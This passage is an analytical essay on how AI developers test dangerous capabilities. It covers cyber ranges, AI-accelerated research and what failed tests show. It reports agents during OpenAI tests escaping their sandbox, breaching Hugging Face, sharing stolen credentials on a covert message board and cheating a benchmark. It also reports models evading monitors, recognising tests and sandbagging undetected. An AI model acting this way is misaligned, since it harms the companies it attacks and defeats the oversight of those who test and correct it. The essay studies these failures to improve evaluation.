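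noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, puts the score on the new benchmark at 39%, and presents this as a fall from 100%. The two numbers may not measure the same thing. On the original benchmark, a flaw earns full credit if any one of five attempts takes control. If 39% is the success rate of single attempts, then five independent attempts at each flaw would succeed at least once on as many as 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). Contamination might then explain only a small part of the drop.

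### A simulated company network

An attack on a browser is complete in itself, but an intruder who wants to cripple a company has to do much more. Researchers use simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out these longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

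AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete success. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment. The July figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

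| Date | Model | The Last Ones completed | Other range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Cooling Tower not completed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Cooling Tower completed in 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Doing Life: step 21 of 23 in 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Doing Life: step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 |

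GPT-5.5 has two different results, which shows how little we can conclude from ten attempts. The rise to seven for Sol is harder to attribute to chance, but as with the ten-step biology project, it may reflect a small change at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a rise from 95% to 99% per step would be enough to explain it.

The ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways. The model started with network access and explicit instructions to attack. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The lack of defenders matters even more because Irregular found that Astra hardly improved on Sol at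 evasion. Evasion presumably includes staying undetected, which ranges without defenders don't test.

The failures also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result doesn't show how skilled it is with industrial equipment. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and a richer attacker might pay for more tokens.

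Doing Life is a partly defended network, with antivirus software on every machine and some outdated protocols turned off. According to OpenAI, AISI considers it about as hard overall as The Last Ones. Sol came within two steps of the end three times but never finished. In a different test, Sol had completed an entire simulated takeover in most of its attempts, and OpenAI still rated it below Critical. That rating was consistent with the whole-attack condition, which requires hardened targets and novel strategies. Completing an attack chain is strong evidence that a model can attack the kind of target in the test, but a developer has to argue separately that it can attack tougher ones.

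### The models in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company by themselves. They were taking ExploitGym and related tests, with some safeguards off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. During the tests, they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and looked for answers on Hugging Face. Accounts of the breach sometimes confuse the models with one another, so the table lists them separately. It draws on OpenAI's technical report and its later statements about Astra.

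| Model | Part in the July events | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| An internal research model, never meant for release | Drove the breach of Hugging Face | Apparently none published; not designated Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards | A smaller part in the same breach | High |
| Another internal model, from Astra's family | Regained control of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July; not linked to the breach | Apparently none published; not designated Critical |
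| GPT-6 Astra | None | Critical from 1 September |

The entries for the two internal models follow from OpenAI's statement in September that Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical. The research model was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents. A developer that judged it by its similarity to Sol would have expected it to be below Critical.

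Between 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to attack Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on the company's live platform. They used previously unknown flaws, copied four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines within 13 hours of controlling a single worker.

Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents reproduced an attack that the research model had worked out and ran code on another Hugging Face worker, but its attempts to go further into the system failed. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data, in one case using a credential that another agent had shared. This fits a High rating fairly well, since Sol could follow a route that another model had opened but didn't find the main route itself.

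It is less clear whether the research model met the Critical threshold. It came close to the whole-attack condition by carrying out a novel attack on a live company with only a test question as its aim. But the agents began with working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, and OpenAI doesn't describe the company's systems as hardened. Having the credentials didn't necessarily make the rest of the attack easy, but it does make the event a poor measure of what the model could do to a more careful victim.

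### What the breach revealed that tests had missed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents that should have been isolated from one another built a shared message board. They used it to divide up the work and pass on tools and stolen credentials, so one agent could start where another had stopped. Tests normally score each attempt separately, but the ability that mattered here was that of a large group with a shared memory, which no single agent's score would have predicted.

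The benchmark scores did not reflect any of this. Before July, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the secret string by cheating, but they carried on because they had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents did not raise their scores by breaking into a company.

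The breach also showed what the models would do unasked. Capability tests can't show this because they instruct the model to attack. OpenAI has since built tests of this behaviour from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with a tempting shortcut through the surrounding infrastructure. Sol went for the shortcut in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The scenarios differ, and this kind of behaviour may depend so much on the scenario that neither result predicts the next real case.

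Real events also have weaknesses as evidence. Nobody controlled the conditions of this breach, and two models contributed to it at the same time. It proves that these agents could do what they did in that setting, though OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. A single breach can't establish a success rate, and nobody can repeat it with a different model to see whether the result changes.

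### Why a standard cannot wait for incidents

A capability threshold exists so that safeguards are ready before the harm occurs. Waiting for a real attack could defeat that purpose, even though safeguards are burdensome and no other evidence is as convincing. With the sudden or unstoppable harms that OpenAI tracks, the first convincing incident may be the catastrophe itself. The Hugging Face incident was mild by comparison. The agents were trying to get test answers, and an attacker with the same access could have had a more harmful goal.

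A rule that waits for incidents would also depend on the developer's staff to notice when one has begun. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and OpenAI says the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The cyber tests resumed three days after the outage of 4 July.

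The later review had the same gap. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only. Their review therefore covers the breach, but most of the information about the earlier weeks comes from OpenAI.

Identifying the source of the attack also took time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI's models as the source. OpenAI made the link on 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems led its investigators to find Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI had the agents' records and could match them with Hugging Face's. A company attacked by a criminal using a model would seldom have such records, and might never learn that a model had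 carried out most of the attack.

For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe. A new model has no record, and good safeguards would keep even a very dangerous model's record clean, so it would be a mistake to remove them because of that record. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, since no one can recall the copies after an incident. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability between these models and the leading ones was smaller than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, though it doesn't claim that they will match the latest jumps as quickly.

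OpenAI learned what Astra could do from laboratory tests before release, and the makers of the browser and the operating system received reports of the flaws. But early testing carries its own risk, since the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. A test of complete attacks is only as safe as its environment, and the model being tested is meant to look for ways through barriers. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while it works. On 1 October, AISI described security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

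## AI research ability and observed acceleration

An AI company can observe its own research speeding up, whereas it can't start an outbreak to check whether its biology tests were right. It has records of when it trained each model, how much computing power it used and how well the model scored, even for models it never released. In 2026, Anthropic and METR used such records to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The estimate was so close to the company's threshold that people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

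### From faster research to weaker oversight

The pathway begins with a model that can do useful research. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a company gets its next model sooner if it hands much of its coding and experimentation to such a model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, which strictly means that an AI system develops its own successor with no human involvement.) The next model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner, and each round leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor. Eventually people miss a dangerous flaw in a model capable enough to do severe harm. That last step is about as vague as it was for autonomous replication, but a company can check the earlier ones.

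The loop may not sustain itself, because improvements can become harder to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast and that the first generation takes 12 months to develop.

| Research needed, compared with the previous generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
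| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.8 times as much | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |

Progress accelerates only in the top row. In the bottom row, each generation takes longer than the last, even though AI still helps a lot (without it, the fifth generation would take more than ten years). A company that finds AI speeding up its research therefore doesn't yet know whether the speed-up will grow.

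Computing power is another possible limit. If half of a project's duration is spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips, a model that did everything else instantly would only double the pace, unless it also chose better experiments. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis.

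Human review is a safeguard, but it also slows research down. If people have to read and approve everything a model contributes, research can go no faster than they can read. A company that relaxes review to gain speed gives up that protection.

Some evidence suggests that oversight is already getting harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked the model to perform certain acts of sabotage. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from its system card. Because the GPT-6 Astra results come largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade the monitors, they are better evidence of what the monitors can catch than of what the model would do unasked. OpenAI otherwise found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety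 and security restrictions.

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6.2 Astra also includes pathways that don't depend on faster research. A model doing research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. This could pass for ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but weaken the safety measures for later models. A research agent might also obtain credentials or a model's weights. Either problem could occur while a company's research continued at its old pace, so measuring research speed would not detect it.

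### Leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met by either a leading indicator, which changes before the effect people are worried about, or a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, and the lagging indicator is several months in which generations of models arrive five times as fast as in 2024.

AI can advance considerably while developers wait for the lagging indicator. At five times the 2024 pace, three months of confirmation would allow as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. That is about three improvements the size of OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3.

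It's also unclear what counts as a generation. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, then released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after that. The step from o1 to o3 took roughly twenty weeks, so if each of these releases is a generation, OpenAI is moving at about two to two and a half times the 2024 pace. If GPT-6.2 Astra is only a refinement of GPT-6 Astra, the pace is slower. OpenAI could settle this by choosing a measure of progress in advance.

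A leading indicator avoids the delay, but like any proxy, it can differ from what it is meant to track. An agent could outperform human scientists on every research test and still barely speed up the company if chips were the main constraint.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI reported in July that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model it released that did, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Mowshowitz's review lists the five tests OpenAI used, the first two in an initial stage of testing and the other three in a second stage.

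| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy |
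| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and compete against reference solutions |

Each task has either a definite answer or a number to improve, and somebody else has already decided it is worth doing. The debugging test is probably the closest to a researcher's daily work because the failures are real. NanoGPT resembles that work less, since a trick that saves time on a small model may do nothing for a large one. But Mowshowitz noticed a huge jump in the NanoGPT score and took it as a sign of how quickly AI goes from barely helping with a task to helping a lot.

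The High threshold describes the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and none of the five tests measures that effect. To estimate it from the scores, OpenAI has to judge how much of its researchers' work resembles the tests. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company. Astra and Sol have almost the same score on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so general ability can't have separated the two models. The research tests, or what OpenAI's staff saw when they used the models, must have separated them.

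OpenAI could measure the effect more directly by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few weeks before the others, then comparing how much the two groups got done. This would be an uplift trial with the people the threshold is about, and unlike a trial in biology, it would not need a proxy for the dangerous task.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling, when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. A doubling gives a much earlier warning than OpenAI's fivefold increase. Less progress also happens while the company confirms it, since three months at twice the old pace produce only six months' worth.

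Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

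METR also made its own estimate, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

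Three unreleased models had a large influence on this result. Mowshowitz points out that, with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then went back to its usual pace, which would not be a sustained acceleration. The unreleased models continued along the steeper line, and Anthropic now says that a change of slope fits its scores better than a jump.

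Other estimates show how much depends on the method.

| Estimate, 2026 | How many times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's index, November | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
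| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, November | 1.88 (1.62–2.28) |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 partly reflects better data about the same months, so it is not proof that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included data from new, unreleased models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the figure of 1.4 and reports that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The number may be lower because, as Mowshowitz suggests, Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on the index and was catching up. A company can do that by putting more money and attention into what the index measures, even if the most advanced models across the industry improve no faster than before. METR mentions two other reasons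 its estimate may be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Nearly all of these figures and intervals are above 1, so Anthropic's progress on such tasks has probably sped up. They are much less useful for deciding whether the pace has doubled. For Mythos 5.2, 32 of Anthropic's 100 fits of the trend gave a figure of 2 or more.

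### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Anthropic's statements about its threshold concern how much AI speeds up its research, so the cause of an acceleration matters as well as its size. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause of the current acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

If the total is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.72 times its former level, which is below the threshold of 2. The total would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to reach 2, and 2.25 is inside METR's interval. So even people who accept METR's central estimates can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, depending on whether they count the whole acceleration or only the part AI caused.

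The 80% is also the number that outsiders are least able to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The second reason resembles OpenAI's for keeping its biological scenarios secret, and seems just as genuine. But Anthropic was then preparing to go public, so it also had an ordinary business reason to protect its methods.

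Some public evidence suggests that the acceleration had other causes, at least at the beginning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted scores withheld from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were an advance in method that people could have made without help from AI. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues that a discovery, a hiring spree or a new supply of data could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is reasonable, though a series of separate discoveries could also keep progress fast for a year.

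AI has so far contributed mostly by assisting researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. METR's comments on Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suggest that this may change. An early version of the model solved a clear majority of tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work, though METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research.

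### Self-ratings and staff surveys

Anthropic also has an automation index, which measures how much of its research and development Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people supervising the work. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 still put the acceleration at less than twofold, which seems at first hard to reconcile with the rise in the index.

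The two are compatible because handing over part of the work speeds up only that part. If the 26% is a share of research time and Claude now does that work instantly, the remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so research overall goes 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, or from research that would not have happened otherwise. The index leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, although METR found that such assistance drove most of the progress.

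The index's ratings may also be biased because Anthropic used its own models to make them. A model may give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or miss mistakes it would also make. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, part of the increase could come from more lenient ratings. Claude's role has very probably grown, given the size of the increase, but 26% shouldn't be taken as a precise share. Anthropic could test the ratings by having researchers rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

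Staff surveys give much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, employees who used the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

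By the same arithmetic, a person's gain can be much larger than the company's. If AI makes 52% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12) = 1.9 times as fast, which happens to match METR's estimate. If AI made that 52% only six times as fast, the whole would still go about 1.8 times as fast, so the productivity that employees report could double with little change in the company's pace.

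This assumes that the employees are right about their own work, which is doubtful. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People can remember how long a task took with a model, but they have to imagine how long it would have taken without one. They may also count tasks they would never have done by hand. Surveys can help a company learn which kinds of work have changed, but they can't show whether its progress has doubled.

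### Observing or expecting a doubling

Anthropic's policy applies the threshold when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double its overall research progress. The day after the release, it updated its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

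Mowshowitz thinks the observed evidence was already enough, since a company with an estimate of 1.88 and an interval reaching 2.28 can't be confident that it is below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR also read the policy and her colleagues' report as meaning that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also calls it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below a doubling, because the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. He gives no other evidence, and a company may have ordinary reasons to change a model before release.

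The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the system card is about one model and the S-1 is about the company. But the pathway depends on the company's pace, and an unreleased model can speed up Anthropic's research just as well as a released one. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic had finished training a newer model. An assessment tied to each release will therefore tend to lag behind the research it is meant to track. The word "expect" in the policy is a way to deal with this delay. Anthropic evidently needs one, since it acknowledges in the S-1 that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

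## What a failed test shows

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is able to do it, but a failure shows only that the model didn't do the task on that occasion. The model may lack the ability, or it may not have tried, and evaluators need to know which before deciding that existing precautions are enough.

Developers rely heavily on failed tests. Under OpenAI's framework, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below High if it scores under the indicative thresholds on the automated tests, and may then recommend no further action. Versions that OpenAI later makes by fine-tuning or compressing the model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. If the tests missed a dangerous capability in the original model, that error therefore carries over to the later versions.

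### Why a capable model fails

Testers may have stopped after too few attempts. In Irregular's long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, but according to OpenAI it solved six of the ten scenarios at least once. A tester who ran each scenario once would expect about three successes. Rarer abilities are even easier to miss. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts on a set of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. If every task had that success rate, ten attempts at one task would all fail 88% of the time, and a tester would need about 230 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success.

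The remedy is to run more attempts and report how many tasks the model solved at least once, as well as its average success rate. The number of attempts needed depends on the threat model. An attacker who can try a thousand times unnoticed needs only one success, but if each failure alerts the victim, the model has to be fairly reliable.

A weak scaffold can also hide an ability. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) pointed out that advances in scaffolding had substantially raised what existing models could do. OpenAI's policy is to test with the best available scaffolds and the most capable settings, to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get the model to do. This can never fully solve the problem, because a test team has only a few weeks, and many more people will use the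 model over the following year. OpenAI says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

A low computing limit has a similar effect. Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. Testers can allow more time and computing, and they can plot success against the amount used. If the model was still improving when it reached the limit, as Mythos Preview was on AISI's simulated network, the failure mostly reflects the limit. A curve that has been flat for a long time is better evidence of inability.

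Evaluators usually deal with refusals by testing a helpful-only model. OpenAI's other method is to count refusals as correct answers, which would give a perfect score to a model that refused every question. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's biology scores mostly to safety training, which made the model refuse more, rather than to greater ability. The helpful-only model isn't always stronger than the safety-trained one, as the SHP2 protein test showed, so OpenAI sensibly reports whichever score is higher.

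Sometimes the test is faulty. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, an earlier test of research ability, partly because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, so failing them was not evidence that a model lacked the ability. To catch such faults, testers can have a person or a reference solution complete each task in the same environment, read the records of failed attempts, and investigate any score below what guessing would produce, such as Astra's zero on the protein-binding test.

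Further training is the most general remedy. Clymer and colleagues propose that people carry out the proxy task themselves and then train the model on records of their work. If the model still fails, a poor prompt is much less likely to be the reason. They prefer this to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward but doesn't directly push the model to explore. Failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence. Training on demonstrations can fail too, for instance if there are too few examples or the model would do the task differently from the people who demonstrated it.

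OpenAI's framework gives this kind of training as an example of how to test a model whose weights will be released, since anyone could then train it. That is a reasonable way to match the test to the attacker's access. But training can also uncover an ability that the model has but isn't showing, so it is worth doing even when the weights won't be released.

### A lower bound that has to do the work of an upper bound

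OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. The Astra system card lists what might bring out more: additional prompting or training, longer runs, new kinds of interaction and different scaffolds. Showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound, so the developer also has to judge how much more capability better elicitation could reveal.

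Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the problem into a formula. They place all dangers on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity r(u) at each level u. If the threshold is at T and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests fail to detect the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to y.

Suppose, for illustration, that sensitivity is a constant 0.5 per unit. The tests would miss a model one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a model four units past it 14% of the time. On average, the highest level they detected would be about two units below the model's true level. A developer relying on these tests would usually learn that a model had crossed the threshold some time after it happened, even if every test was run honestly and scored correctly.

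Bova and colleagues assume that a model never passes a test above its true level. Astra's perfect score on old browser flaws, some of which it may have remembered, shows that a model sometimes can. They also assume that every danger can be placed on one scale, which simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful for models that are strong in some areas and weak in others. Their practical advice doesn't depend much on either assumption. They recommend that developers divide their effort between tests close to the current best estimate of a model's ability and tests of much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in ability doesn't go unnoticed for long.

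### How far a failure should change an estimate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks before testing that a model has a 30% chance of having some dangerous ability. Capable models fail the test 40% of the time, for the reasons above, and incapable ones fail it 98% of the time, with the rest passing by luck or through a grading error. Of 1,000 such models, 120 of the 300 capable ones would fail, as would 686 of the 700 incapable ones. Capable models would therefore account for 120 of the 806 failures, so after a failure the developer should still think there is about a 15% chance that the model has the ability.

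If better elicitation cut the failure rate of capable models from 40% to 5%, only 15 capable models would fail, alongside the same 686 incapable ones, and the chance that a model that fails is capable would fall to 2%. The same failed test is therefore stronger evidence that a model is incapable when the testers have tried harder to elicit the capability.

| Chance of the ability before the test | After a failure, if capable models fail 40% of the time | After a failure, if capable models fail 5% of the time |
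|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% | 7% |

A pass on the weaker test is much more informative than a failure. It would raise the probability that the model is capable from 30% to 93%, since 180 capable models would pass and only 14 incapable ones would. This is why a developer can show that a model has an ability with one good demonstration but needs a lot of careful work to show that it doesn't.

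Repeating a weak test helps only if its failures have separate causes. If the causes are independent, a second failure would lower the 15% estimate to 7%, and a third to 3%. But if the model fails because it refuses, or because the scaffold is missing a tool, it will fail again for the same reason and the estimate should stay at about 15%. Repeated low scores from one test set-up may therefore add little evidence beyond the first.

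The 40% is the hardest number to obtain. A developer could estimate it by giving the test, under the same conditions, to models it already knows are capable and counting how many fail. When a new model succeeds at something an older one failed, it would also be worth retesting the older model with the new tools to see whether it really lacked the capability.

### No successes in seven tasks

When a test has few tasks, failing all of them is only limited evidence that a model lacks the ability, however good the elicitation. If testers draw n tasks at random from a class on which the model's true success rate is p, the chance that the model fails all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With seven tasks and a true rate of 35%, that chance is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. Astra's result on Irregular's Elite challenges, no successes in seven tasks, is therefore compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of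 up to about 35%.

| Tasks attempted, all failed | Highest true success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Seven failures would be surprising only if the true success rate were above 35%, though this doesn't mean that 35% is likely. At a true rate of 10%, the model would fail all seven about half the time, and an attacker who tried 20 similar targets would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. The null result of the laboratory trial with novices has the same weakness, since it couldn't exclude a doubling of their success rate.

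The calculation is valid only if the tasks are drawn at random from one class, and test designers seldom choose tasks that way. If all seven targets share a defence that the model can't get past, the test is closer to one observation than to seven. If the targets are tougher than those an attacker would choose, the model's success rate in real attacks could be above 35%. Extra attempts at the same seven tasks would measure the model's performance on them more precisely, but wouldn't add information about other tasks.

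### Models that recognise tests and models that hold back

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In sandbagging, the model also does worse on purpose. Awareness alone is no reason to throw out a low score, because a model could recognise a test and still try its hardest. However, awareness lets a model behave differently during tests.

Awareness of being tested has become common. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed it in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at a high setting, where GPT-5.5 expressed it in 27.7%. The rate depends a lot on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation, 9.6% of runs showed awareness, compared with 2.8% for Sol. These counts exclude any awareness that a model doesn't write down in its reasoning. Mowshowitz's review of Google's safety report on Gemini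 4 Argon likewise describes much higher awareness, with mixed evidence on whether it affected the results.

Most of this evidence comes from behavioural tests, and a model with the goal of looking good would have a reason to act differently in them. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. OpenAI found that Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI removed every coding task in which either model had shown awareness, so visible awareness doesn't explain that difference. Awareness can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI could not tell whether it would have attacked a target it believed was real.

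The findings on sandbagging matter more for ability tests. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The monitor caught none of Astra's on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concedes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

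As in the sabotage tests, Astra was following instructions, so the result shows an ability, not a tendency. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide anything, Astra didn't try to conceal its underperformance on the knowledge test. The result still removes one source of reassurance. A monitor that misses nine cases in ten will usually find nothing whether or not the model is sandbagging, so finding nothing is an uninformative failed test.

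Sandbagging can make a negative result much weaker evidence. Capable models fail the better test from the earlier example only 5% of the time when they try, but suppose that a capable model might sandbag and would then always fail.

| Chance that a capable model sandbags | Chance that a model is capable after it fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 18.7% |

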